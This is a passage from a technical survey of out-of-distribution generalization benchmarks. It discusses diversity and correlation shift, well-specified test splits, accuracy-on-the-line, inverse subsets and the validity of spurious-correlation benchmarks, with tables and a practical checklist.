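Most datasets lie near one axis or the other. Ye and colleagues place PACS, OfficeHome, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17 on the diversity side, and Colored MNIST, CelebA and NICO on the correlation side. This fits a remark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz that Colored MNIST is the only one of their seven datasets where the environment probably affects how images relate to labels. Removing unstable correlations would therefore help little on the other six.

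The exact figures are less reliable than the grouping. Camelyon17's value of 1.07 is above the maximum of 1 and has a standard error of 0.80. NICO has the lowest value of the three correlation datasets, but the highest when calculated by hand. In its pooled training data, only 4% of the pictures taken on snow show an animal and the rest show vehicles, while in the test data 90% show an animal. The network may not have learned to recognise scenery from so few images, or the same kind of scenery may vary so much between pictures that many values fall between the two thresholds and count towards neither shift.

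ImageNet-V2 has the opposite problem. It was collected to resemble ImageNet, and people can hardly tell the two apart. It has ten images per class, so each class's density in eight dimensions is estimated from only ten points, and some of the measured 0.49 may be noise.

### How methods rank on each kind of shift

Ye and colleagues ran ERM and 15 other methods on both groups of datasets. On each dataset, they scored a method +1 if its accuracy was above ERM's by more than ERM's standard error, −1 if it was below by more than that, and 0 otherwise. They then added up the scores. RSC stands for representation self-challenging. GroupDRO gives more weight to environments with larger errors, VREx penalises differences in risk between environments, and MMD matches feature distributions. DANN is the adversarial method of Ganin and colleagues.

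| Method | Diversity side, average | Diversity score | Colored MNIST | CelebA | NICO | Correlation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC | 71.1% | +2 | 28.6% | 85.9% | 74.3% | −1 |
| ERM | 70.5% | 0 | 29.9% | 87.2% | 72.1% | 0 |
| IRM | 70.3% | −1 | 60.2% | 85.4% | 73.3% | 0 |
| VREx | 70.0% | −1 | 56.3% | 87.3% | 71.5% | +1 |
| MMD | 69.7% | +2 | 50.7% | 86.0% | 68.9% | −1 |
| DANN | 69.6% | −2 | 24.5% | 86.0% | 69.4% | −3 |
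| CORAL | 69.5% | 0 | 30.0% | 86.3% | 70.8% | −1 |
| GroupDRO | 68.9% | −1 | 32.5% | 87.5% | 71.0% | +1 |

No method scores higher than ERM on both diversity shift and correlation shift. RSC, MMD and SagNet score higher than ERM on diversity shift but lower on correlation shift, while VREx and GroupDRO show the opposite pattern. Ye and colleagues conclude that anyone proposing a method should test it on both kinds of dataset.

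However, the scores ignore the size of a difference. MMD ties for the best diversity score even though its average is 0.8 points below ERM's. Its average is lower because it loses 4.3 points on Terra Incognita and gains less elsewhere. ERM's standard error on PACS rounds to zero, so CORAL's lead of 0.1 points there counts as much as IRM's lead of 30 points on Colored MNIST.

The accuracies only partly support the idea that DomainBed hid the benefits of specialised methods because it lacked correlation shift. The benefits are large on Colored MNIST, but no method beats ERM by more than 0.3 points on CelebA or 2.2 points on NICO, where standard errors are about 2. Compared with ERM, IRM gains 30 points on Colored MNIST, loses 1.8 on CelebA and gains 1.2 on NICO. This may be because the invariant features probably determine the labels in the two photograph datasets but not in Colored MNIST.

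### What the measure takes for granted

The definitions assume that invariant features alone determine the label. Ye and colleagues use this assumption to prove a limit on how accurately any network can tell the environments apart. In the original Colored MNIST, the limit would be 69%, the accuracy of checking whether colour matches the digit's shape. Comparing colour with the label reaches 87.5%, because the labels were randomly flipped and so contain information that the image lacks. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the best-known dataset with correlation shift, although the procedure still detects the shift.

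Even when the assumption holds, the result depends on which features the network keeps. Suppose shape fully determines the label, and colour agrees with the label 85% of the time in training and 10% in testing. Colour alone has a correlation shift of 0.75, but if the eight numbers record both shape and colour, they determine the label in both environments and the shift is 0. In the original Colored MNIST, where shape doesn't fully determine the label, recording both gives a shift of 0.61. The network doesn't need to record shape, since it receives the label separately, but the training objective doesn't prevent it from doing so.

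Estimates of shift vary with the network used. On Colored MNIST, Ye and colleagues obtained correlation shifts of 0.77 to 0.83 with their smallest network and 0.58 to 0.68 with ResNet-18, a common image network. With EfficientNet-b0, they obtained 0.16 to 0.77 after 500 training epochs and 0.82 to 0.98 after 4,000. They report no significant difference between architectures in t-tests, but those p-values can be reproduced only by combining the correlation estimates with the diversity estimates, which are all close to zero. On the correlation estimates alone, the difference between the smallest network and ResNet-18 is highly significant. On PACS, diversity shift dominated with every network, though some estimates were as high as 2.7.

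The definitions also assume that labels are equally frequent in training and testing. Step 1 ensures this by balancing the classes, so neither figure reflects a change in label frequencies, such as the different mix of species at each camera location. If the labels are noisy, balancing can also make an invariant feature look spurious. Suppose 90% of the test digits in Colored MNIST are 5 to 9, instead of half. After balancing, a digit from 5 to 9 has label 1 in only 56% of test cases, compared with 75% in training, and shape has a correlation shift of 0.16.

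The procedure also assumes that every value of the invariant features occurs in both environments. If a cartoon dog has an outline that no photographed dog has, the procedure counts the outline as diversity shift, just as it would a new background. A method that ignores spurious features could handle the new background but not the new outline. A high diversity shift therefore does not show whether invariant features would help.

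A high correlation shift also doesn't mean that a cue is harmful, because the formula ignores the direction of the change. If colour agreed with the label in 60% of training images and all test images, the shift would be 0.40, but a rule based on colour would classify every test image correctly. Ye and colleagues warn that neither correlation shift nor diversity shift measures difficulty.

*NICO++*, a larger successor to NICO, uses an alternative pair of measures: covariate shift, a change in the inputs, and concept shift, a change in how inputs relate to labels. It treats low concept shift as a merit in a benchmark. However, a benchmark with no concept shift can still have a large correlation shift. If shape determines the label, for example, reversing the correlation between colour and label produces a large correlation shift in colour but no concept shift, because every possible image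 keeps the same label.

### Tuning and pretraining can change the ranking

DomainBed offers three ways to choose a method's settings:

- **Training-domain validation** picks the model with the best accuracy on held-back data from the training environments.
- **Leave-one-domain-out validation** holds out each training environment in turn, averages the accuracies on the held-out environments, and retrains with the best settings on all of them.
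- **Test-domain validation**, or oracle selection, uses data from the test environment. DomainBed limits it to 20 queries, one per setting, and checks only the final state of each model.

IRM scored 51.8%, 36.3% and 70.2% on Colored MNIST under these methods, in that order, averaged over the three environments with each held out in turn. ERM scored 52.0%, 34.2% and 58.5%. Over all seven datasets, IRM ranks eighth of nine with training-domain validation and second with test-domain validation. Colored MNIST accounts for all of this rise in rank. On the other six datasets, IRM still averages 1.8 points below ERM, even with test-domain validation.

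Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider test-domain validation a valid way to benchmark methods, and they recommend that anyone who proposes a method also specify how to tune it. Ye and colleagues used test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and CelebA, on the grounds that high training accuracy on these datasets often goes with low test accuracy. They used training-domain validation for PACS, OfficeHome and Terra Incognita. This choice is defensible, but it means the two groups of datasets differ in how the methods were tuned as well as in the kind of shift.

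Yu and colleagues trained a model on three environments of the *NICO++* dataset and measured how much validation on the test domains improved its accuracy. Choosing settings separately for each of three test environments raised average accuracy by 1.26 points, and choosing one setting for all three raised it by 0.72 points. Both gains are larger than the 0.2-point difference between CORAL and ERM in DomainBed.

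Yu and colleagues also question DomainBed's use of a network pretrained on ImageNet, whose labelled photographs resemble some of the test data. On OfficeHome, training only the last layer of this network gave 67.9% accuracy and training the whole network gave 65.5%, so most of the accuracy evidently came from pretraining and not from the three styles used for training. With MoCo-v2, a network pretrained without labels, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and training the whole network gave 57.3%. Yu and colleagues see this as evidence that labelled pretraining leaks information about the test data, but it could also mean that a single layer cannot make good use of the features MoCo-v2 learns.

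Starting from MoCo-v2 weights moved RSC from seventh to second among ten methods and Fishr from third to eighth, while SWAD stayed first. But some changes in rank reflect tiny differences in accuracy. In a third comparison, which used a vision transformer, only 0.4 points separated second place from seventh.

### Uses of the distinction in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now often organise their experiments around the two shifts. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) presents its method as effective against both, with results on Colored MNIST and five datasets of real images. However, the tuning used data from the test environment.

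*Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) reports a lead of more than 20 points on NICO and about 10 on PACS over the methods in *OoD-Bench*. Its method builds on a large model pretrained on images and text, whereas *OoD-Bench* trained its networks for NICO from scratch because NICO's classes overlap with ImageNet's. Much of the lead on NICO therefore probably comes from pretraining rather than better handling of correlation shift.

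Colored MNIST is now also used to test AI systems that do research. *FML-bench* (2026) gives such systems DomainBed's ERM code and the task of raising its accuracy on unseen environments of that dataset. The results on CelebA and NICO suggest that an improvement achieved in the same way as IRM's may not carry over to photographs.

In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) applied the idea of diversity shift to tabular data. For each of 40 regression datasets, they used an evolutionary search to find a connected region in the middle of the data that models handled badly, then held it out of training and tested on it. A model built from smooth curves for single variables and pairs of variables lost less accuracy on these regions than LightGBM, a standard method based on decision trees (p = 0.006). They did not examine correlation shift, and Ye and colleagues' formula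 for it would not have applied directly because it sums over a discrete set of labels.

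## Checking that reliance on the cue costs test accuracy

A cue's relation to the label can change a great deal between training and testing without lowering the accuracy of a model that relies on the cue, because the cue may have become more reliable. Salaudeen and colleagues therefore call a training and test split well-specified if the best predictor that uses all correlations in the training data does worse in testing than the best predictor that uses only invariant features. On a misspecified split, using every correlation doesn't lower test accuracy, so a high test score is not evidence that a model ignores the cue.

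### How far the cue must weaken

Colour predicts the label better than shape in the pooled training data of Colored MNIST (85% against 75%), so the most accurate predictor always follows colour. The table shows the accuracy it would have in test environments where colour agrees with the label at different rates. The first row is the benchmark's actual test environment.

| Colour agrees with label in testing | Following colour | Following shape | Well-specified? |
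|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 75% | yes |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | yes |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | break-even |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | no |

Relying on colour can lower test accuracy even if the correlation between colour and label doesn't reverse. When colour agrees with the label 50% of the time, it is uninformative, and a model that relies on it loses 25 points. At 80% agreement, the cue is weaker than in training but following it is still the best policy, so the test split would favour the models it was meant to expose. A correlation shift of just over 0.10 is therefore enough for reliance on colour to lower accuracy, if agreement falls.

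The break-even point depends on the measure of success. Under cross-entropy, the predictor that does best in training combines shape and colour into a probability, and it does worse than shape alone only when agreement falls below about 70%.

For more general data, Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo (2024), in *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, give a condition under which a split is a reliable test: the cue's correlation with the label reverses, or its signal-to-noise ratio falls far enough. A small Gaussian example shows what "far enough" can mean. Let the label be −1 or 1, and let the invariant feature and the cue each equal the label plus independent standard normal noise in training. The best predictor adds the two and takes the sign, which is right 92% of the time, compared with 84% for the invariant feature alone. In testing, let the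 cue equal $m$ times the label plus noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The split is well-specified if

$$\frac{1+m}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}} < 1$$

If the noise stays the same, $m$ must fall from 1 to below 0.41. If $m$ stays at 1, the standard deviation of the noise must rise above 1.73. A cue that disappears ($m = 0$, $\sigma = 1$) lowers accuracy to 76%, and one that reverses ($m = -1$) lowers it to 50%. The threshold depends on the cue's strength in training, but if the noise is constant, the cue must always lose more than half that strength.

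#### The same dataset can give good and bad splits

Only one of DomainBed's three splits of Colored MNIST is well-specified, the one that holds out the environment where colour agrees with the label 10% of the time. When the 90% environment is held out, colour agrees with the label in 80% of one training environment and 10% of the other, or 45% overall. The most accurate predictor then follows shape and loses no accuracy in testing. The same happens when the 80% environment is held out, where overall agreement in training is 50%. A perfect learner of the training correlations would score 75%, 75% and 10% on the three splits, an average of 53%. ERM averaged 52.0% in DomainBed, probably because it did very badly on one split and well on the other two, rather than performing at a mediocre level on all three.

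Adding a training environment can also remove the difficulty. Salaudeen and Koyejo tried this with the reversed environment as the hardest test. When colour agreed with the label in 70% of the extra environment's examples, accuracy in the worst environment stayed far below the median. When it agreed in 20%, the gap was much smaller. This is probably because colour agrees with the label in 80% of the pooled training data in the first case but 63% in the second, which is below the 75% for shape.

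*Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a causal assumption about the data, ERM's best solution corresponds to an invariant predictor. In the paper's regressions, larger shifts brought the learned models closer to the true one. ERM may therefore do well on a benchmark because the training environments differ enough to keep it from relying on the cue, and not only because the cue still predicts the label in the test data.

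#### Labels that invariant features settle

The definition compares ideal predictors, so it is poorly suited to tasks whose invariant features fully determine the label. If the training data for such a task covers every combination of feature values, the best predictor doesn't need the cue. The ideal predictors with and without the cue then agree on every input, so no split can be well-specified. Waterbirds would fail to meet the definition for this reason, although ERM does badly on its worst group. For such data, it is more useful to compare models trained on the same finite sample, one with access to the cue and one without.

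### Accuracy on the line

Nobody can calculate the two ideal predictors for photographs, so Salaudeen and colleagues look for a sign of misspecification in the scores of many trained models. The sign is a strong positive correlation across models between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, known as accuracy on the line.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) used more than 3,000 models to establish how common the pattern is. For each pair of datasets, they trained models on the first, varying the architecture, training time, amount of data and other settings. They then plotted each model's accuracy on data from the second dataset against its accuracy on held-out data from the first.

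They plotted $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This probit scale stretches differences near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 98% to 99% covers slightly more distance than a rise from 50% to 60%. Without a scale like this, any line would bend near the top because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

The table gives some of their fits, where $R^2$ is the square of the correlation. FMoW and iWildCam come from WILDS, a collection of benchmarks with real-world shifts.

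| Shift | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a new sample of the same classes | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW: satellite images from 2002–2013 to 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam: new camera traps, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam: new camera traps, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Classical methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks, and longer training or more data moved a model along its line. The lines lay below the diagonal, so models still lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount.

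Researchers came to treat this regularity as evidence that harmful cues are rare. The plots showed that models with higher in-distribution accuracy also did better out-of-distribution. If models gained in-distribution accuracy by relying on cues that fail elsewhere, the best ones in-distribution should do worst out-of-distribution. In a later large study, Wenzel and colleagues also found no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and they advised practitioners to concentrate on in-distribution error.

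Miller and colleagues more cautiously suggested that a single metric might simplify model development, but left open whether raising in-distribution accuracy was the best way to raise out-of-distribution accuracy. They also reported exceptions such as Camelyon17, where models look for tumours in tissue slides from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% on the new slides.

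### Why a well-specified split should break the line

Colored MNIST shows the connection between the slope of the line and the definition of a well-specified split. Suppose that a model follows colour on a randomly chosen fraction $p$ of images and shape on the rest, and that colour agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of test images. Its accuracy is

$$\text{training: } 0.75 + 0.10\,p \qquad\qquad \text{testing: } 0.75 + (q - 0.75)\,p$$

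Across models with different values of $p$, test accuracy falls as training accuracy rises whenever $q$ is below 0.75, which is exactly when the split is well-specified. In the original test environment, each percentage point gained in training accuracy lowers test accuracy by 6.5 points. If $q$ were 0.8, it would raise test accuracy by half a point.

Salaudeen and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal reliance on spurious features. They find that "accuracy on the line", the strong positive correlation between models' in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy, disappears when these conditions hold. A strong correlation is therefore a reason to suspect that a benchmark is misspecified, meaning that its shift does not reveal this reliance.

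The inference needs models that differ in how much they use the cue. Suppose all models classify by colour on half the images and by shape on the rest, and differ only in how accurately they classify by shape, from guessing (50%) to the maximum of 75%. Their training accuracy then ranges from 67.5% to 80% and their test accuracy from 30% to 42.5%. Test accuracy rises with training accuracy in a perfect straight line, even though the split is well-specified and every model scores 37.5 points lower on the test set than in training. A study that mixes very weak and very strong models can show a line for the same reason, because differences in general skill outweigh differences in reliance.

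### What the audit found

Salaudeen and colleagues applied their test to leading out-of-distribution datasets and found that most show accuracy on the line, which suggests that those datasets are misspecified. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), the datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS and included Civil Comments, a collection of reader comments on news sites.

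The way some datasets were built supports the audit's conclusion. *Spawrious* (2023) notes that FMoW's test images were taken several years after its training images but do not reverse the correlations in the training data. One would therefore expect a linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on FMoW, and Miller and colleagues found a nearly perfect one. On the *Spawrious* benchmark, which has deliberately constructed spurious correlations, ERM was the worst method, averaging 7.3 percentage points below the best, whereas in DomainBed the methods were nearly tied.

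A well-specified split, such as one that reverses the cue in testing, can produce a large gap between two methods that are both unfit for use. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) added artificial cues to clinical data and found that specialised methods beat ERM significantly only when the cue was extremely strong in training and flipped in testing. In that setting, ERM did worse than chance, and the specialised methods did better but remained far below ERM trained on data without the added cue.

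Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, when building new benchmarks. Chest X-rays are an obvious place to look, because a pandemic can quickly change which patients hospitals X-ray and which machines they use. A cue such as the type of machine may then lose its old relation to a diagnosis without anyone designing the shift. But whether a given X-ray split is well-specified depends on the direction and size of the change. If the sickest patients are X-rayed on portable machines both before and after the change, traces of the machine may remain a useful cue.

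### Inverse lines hidden by a narrow choice of models

A line might also reflect how researchers chose their models. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested this on Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the dataset's creators had pretrained with different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each by ERM, with ten seeds and for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24,000 more models in sets of 24 last layers, with a penalty that pushed each layer to rely on different features.

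As the number of epochs varied, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital for most of the ten networks. The pattern among ERM models was faint because their in-distribution accuracies were similar. Among the more diverse models, which covered a wider range, accuracy at the new hospital clearly rose with in-distribution accuracy at first and then fell.

The decline disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together. The points formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely varying test accuracy, as Wenzel and colleagues had reported earlier. Choosing models by in-distribution accuracy, as DomainBed's training-domain validation does, has a similar effect because it discards the models that would show a trade-off. Teney and colleagues make this criticism of *Spawrious*,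 which reported no correlation between the two accuracies after tuning every method to 98–99% in-distribution accuracy.

They found inverse correlations on four of five further datasets, including WildTime-arXiv and Waterbirds. In WildTime-arXiv, a model sorts abstracts of scientific papers into 172 categories, and the test papers come from a different period than the training papers. The Waterbirds result, measured by worst-group accuracy, is unsurprising because that dataset has a known, artificial cue. WildTime-arXiv is better evidence that a trade-off can arise without anyone building it in.

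Their results prove that inverse lines occur in real data, but don't show how often. Teney and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency is hard to estimate. They arrange the possible patterns by the size of the shift, in what they call an informal ordering:

| Pattern across models | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rising line | Mild shift | ImageNet to ImageNet-V2 |
| Vertical line or no clear trend | Training data do not determine which features to use | PACS, sketches to photographs |
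| Falling line | Features that help in training mislead in testing | Camelyon17 |
| Low horizontal line | Shift too severe for any model | DomainNet, infographics to quick drawings |

Their terms can confuse readers of both papers. Teney and colleagues use "misspecification" for the third row, where ERM's objective conflicts with test accuracy. Salaudeen and colleagues would call such a split well-specified, because they are judging the benchmark, not the training objective.

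The table also shows why a split without a rising line is not necessarily well-specified. In the last row no model transfers, so the test may be unable to separate models that use the cue from those that don't. Even a falling line has more than one possible cause. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to produce one. A model can use features irrelevant to the task to fit wrong labels, and if those features shift in testing, it makes more errors. The accuracies alone therefore cannot show whether the decline on Camelyon17 comes from a cue, such as the way a hospital stains its slides, or from fitting noise.

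### Subsets in which better models do worse

The relation can also be positive over a whole test set but negative on part of it. In Colored MNIST, for example, if colour agrees with the label in 80% of test images, models that follow colour more often do better overall. But on the other 20% of images, always following colour gives 0% accuracy, while following shape gives 75%.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, devised a method, OODSelect, to search for such subsets when nobody knows the cue. They trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. OODSelect gives every example $j$ a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1, and adjusts the weights by gradient descent to minimise

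$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\, \text{acc}^{s}_{\text{OOD}}\big) + \lambda \Big(S - \sum_j s_j\Big)^2$$

The first term is the correlation, on the probit scale, between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on the weighted test examples. The second term keeps the subset close to a chosen size $S$. One group of models was used to choose the weights and a separate group to compute the final correlation, so the result could not depend on quirks of the models used to choose the weights.

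The table lists the largest subsets they report with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower, which is their threshold for an inverse line. VLCS combines photographs from four older datasets.

| Test set | Examples | Largest inverse subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
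| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Only the chest X-rays have an inverse subset larger than half the test set. The models learned from four X-ray collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and were tested on a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all the test images and −0.60 over the 55,000 in the inverse subset. In PACS, the correlation is positive except in a small part of the data, so the test set as a whole gives little sign of a harmful cue.

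#### What an inverse subset proves

OODSelect looks for a negative correlation, so finding one is not surprising in itself. The stronger evidence comes from three checks. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The most frequently misclassified examples had a correlation near zero, so the method was not just selecting hard examples. The negative correlation weakened but persisted when the models used for selection and testing came from different architecture families. Many separately trained models therefore share whatever produces these subsets.

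Wrong test labels, rather than a spurious cue, could make accuracy on some examples fall as models improve. In a two-class task, a model that identifies the true class 90% of the time matches only 10% of the wrong labels, whereas a model that guesses matches half. This would happen with any architecture. The result for the most misclassified examples counts against this explanation, since accurate models would misclassify wrongly labelled examples most often. It is also implausible that 77% of a chest X-ray collection is mislabelled, but wrong labels could account for part of a small subset such as the 250 images in PACS.

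Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained for these tasks. The models' accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their in-distribution accuracy, with correlations from 0.62 on VLCS to 1.00 on Camelyon17. This fits the idea that the inverse pattern comes from what a model learns on the particular training data. It doesn't show that vision-language models are robust, because both sets of images may be new to them, or both may have been in their training data, as the researchers point out.

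The subsets also don't identify a cue. In the X-ray subset, 39% of images had no abnormalities, compared with 38% in the full test set, which rules out a simple change in label frequencies. The subset did differ significantly in patients' sex and race, and in how often medical devices and certain conditions of the lining of the lungs appeared. For example, the researchers report one category of these lung-lining conditions in 68% of images in the subset and 61% overall. That difference is worth investigating, but it doesn't show that models used the condition, or something associated with it, to make their predictions. For the photographs, automatic descriptions of the subsets, such as "frost" and "motion blur" in Terra Incognita, were too inconsistent to identify a cue.

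The size of the harm is also uncertain, because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy declines, not how steeply. If a better model scores one point higher on the whole X-ray test set but a tenth of a point lower on the selected 77%, it must score nearly five points higher on the rest. A decline that small would matter much less than the correlation of −0.60 suggests. The slope, or the accuracy of the best and worst models on the subset, would be more informative.

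Finally, an inverse subset can exist without any distribution shift. In 15% of Colored MNIST's training images, colour doesn't match the label, and a model does worse on these images the more it relies on colour. Teney and colleagues mention earlier work that found an inversely correlated subset of CIFAR-10. Running OODSelect on held-out in-distribution data would give a baseline. If it finds subsets of the same size and steepness there, the models may well rely on a cue, but the new environment isn't the reason that this reliance lowers accuracy.

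### Whether a line means that the shift is harmless

One can accept everything in the audit and still object to the word "misspecified", because the benchmark may be fine and real shifts may seldom reverse a cue. On this view, a correlation that still helps at a new hospital is not spurious in any sense that matters there, and a practitioner should choose the model with the best in-distribution accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this reading but reply that aggregate accuracy is too narrow a measure of the harm.

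Stanford HAI's example of collapsed lungs shows what each side gets right. Researchers trained a model to detect the condition from X-rays, but many of the images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Suppose that 80% of patients with a collapsed lung have a tube in the images from both the training hospital and a new one, and that nobody else has one. A model that detects only tubes finds 80% of cases at both hospitals. The shift between hospitals does not hurt its performance, and a plot of many models' accuracy at the two hospitals might well show a line. But the model finds none of the untreated patients, the ones a doctor would want it to find.

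So a line can support choosing a model for data with the same mix of cases as the test set, but not a claim that the model ignores the cue, because relying on the cue did not lower accuracy on the test. Terra Incognita is still a reasonable test for someone who plans to put cameras in similar places, even if it is a poor guide to accuracy on animals in scenery where they have never been photographed. Someone who proposes a method for removing spurious cues needs a test where relying on the cue does lower accuracy.

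The correlation also depends on the split and the set of models, so one plot is not enough to call a whole dataset misspecified. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.89 on Terra Incognita after training on three locations and testing on a fourth, but a plot by Wenzel and colleagues for a single pair of locations showed no clear trend. On Camelyon17, different studies have found wide scatter, a falling line and a rising line.

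### A checklist for a new split

1. **Measure the cue on both sides.** If the cue is known, find out how often it agrees with the label in the pooled training data and in the test data. Do this separately for each environment held out, since an average over splits can hide the only one that tests anything.
2. **Train a reference model without the cue.** Mask the cue, or resample the training data so that it no longer predicts the label, and keep the amount of data the same. If ordinary ERM does as well as this model in testing, the split does not penalise reliance. With photographs, check that the mask has not also removed useful parts of the object.
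3. **Vary reliance as well as skill.** Include models from different epochs and seeds, some trained to use different features and some trained on resampled data. Keep those with lower in-distribution accuracy.
4. **Plot the two accuracies on the probit scale.** Look within each architecture and pretrained network before pooling them, and report the slope along with the correlation. A strong rising line is a warning that the split may be misspecified, provided the models differ in their use of the cue.
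5. **Look for other causes of a falling line.** Relabel a sample of the test examples that the best models get wrong. Check whether the losses are concentrated where the cue contradicts the label, as they should be if the cue is responsible.
6. **Divide a test set that shows a rising line.** Use known groups if there are any. If a search such as OODSelect is necessary, confirm the subset on models that played no part in the search, and repeat the search on in-distribution data.
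7. **Fix the rule for choosing models in advance.** On a well-specified split, choosing by in-distribution accuracy can select the very models that depend most on the cue. Any use of test-environment data for tuning should be disclosed and equal for all methods.
8. **State the population the test stands for.** If it is the mix of cases expected in use, overall accuracy answers a practical question whether or not there is a line. If it is a group for whom the cue fails, such as untreated patients, report accuracy on that group and make sure there are enough examples to measure it.

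## Comparing a benchmark with other benchmarks

A test split can penalise reliance on a cue and still be a poor guide to the best method, because another split that penalises it too may favour a different method. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, made such comparisons easier with SubpopBench, a software suite that runs 20 training methods on 12 datasets. (They are a different team from Yang, Lee and colleagues, who wrote *Escaping the SpuriVerse*.)

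### Four benchmarks scored by their worst group

The benchmarks in the table rank methods by worst-group accuracy. The counts describe SubpopBench's versions.

| Benchmark | Label | Cue | Training examples | Groups | Smallest training group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 4 | 56 |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 |
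| CivilComments | toxic comment or not | mention of a religion, race, gender or LGBTQ identity | 148,304 | 16 | 1,003 |
| NICO++ | 60 classes of objects, plants and animals | one of six settings, such as grass or water | 62,657 | 360 | 0 |

NICO++ is unlike the other benchmarks. *Change is Hard* removes from its training data every combination of class and setting with fewer than 75 images, so models are tested on some groups they never saw in training, and reweighting cannot help a group that has no training examples. Most groups also have only 50 test images. Even if a model's true accuracy were 84% in every group, the lowest of 360 group scores would be near 68% by chance. ERM's worst-group accuracy is 37.6%, so some groups are harder than others, but small differences between methods mean little. Four methods score exactly 40.0% with all three random seeds, which suggests that a very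 small group, with few possible scores, determines the result.

Worst-group accuracy also doesn't measure false alarms. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network by ERM, then retrains only its last layer on data with the same number of examples from each group. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 90.4%, but precision on the worse class (the share of predictions of that class that are correct) fell from 76.4% to 63.2%. Yang and colleagues found this trade-off on several datasets and warn that it matters most in uses such as medical diagnosis.

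### How much the rankings disagree

*Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared the published SubpopBench scores across datasets and found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds (91.0%), was the second-worst on NICO++ (23.7%).

Much of the disagreement between benchmarks comes from single methods. Across the 19 methods in the published tables, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ scores is about −0.15, but it is +0.18 without DFR. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.38, and it rises to 0.70 without MMD, which scores 83.9% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. The best method on one benchmark can still do very badly on another, but the benchmarks' rankings of methods do not conflict in general.

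DFR's failure on NICO++ may also have little to do with spurious cues. Its average accuracy there was also lower than ERM's (75.6% compared with 84.5%), as one would expect if there was too little balanced data to retrain a classifier for 60 classes. When Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, so that methods could balance only the classes, DFR came first on both benchmarks, with 89.0% and 38.0%.

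Which method scores best also depends on tuning. The published scores with group labels come from settings chosen on test data. When Bell and colleagues reran the methods with settings chosen on validation data, LISA, which trains on blends of examples from the same or different groups, scored best on Waterbirds.

### Three tests of a benchmark

Bell and colleagues then asked which benchmarks deserve trust. They examined eight from SubpopBench with 22 methods, and proposed three requirements:

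1. **ERM must fail on some group.** They measure the standard deviation of an ERM model's accuracy across groups. If it is close to zero, there is no real worst group to improve.
2. **Methods must get different scores.** The measure here is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
3. **Benchmarks of similar difficulty must rank methods alike.** For each pair of benchmarks they correlate the methods' scores, and check whether the correlation falls as the benchmarks become less similar. They call this convergent validity, a term from the theory of measurement.

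Similarity in the third test means similarity in $K$, a statistic for how much harder the spurious cue makes the task. One trains the same network twice, once by ERM and once with each example weighted by the inverse of its group's size. On Waterbirds, a waterbird on land then counts about 62 times as much as an example from the largest group. $K$ compares how well the two models explain the labels $Y$ of the worst group's test inputs $X$:

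$$K = \log \frac{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{reweighted}})}{P(Y \mid X, M_{\text{ERM}})}$$

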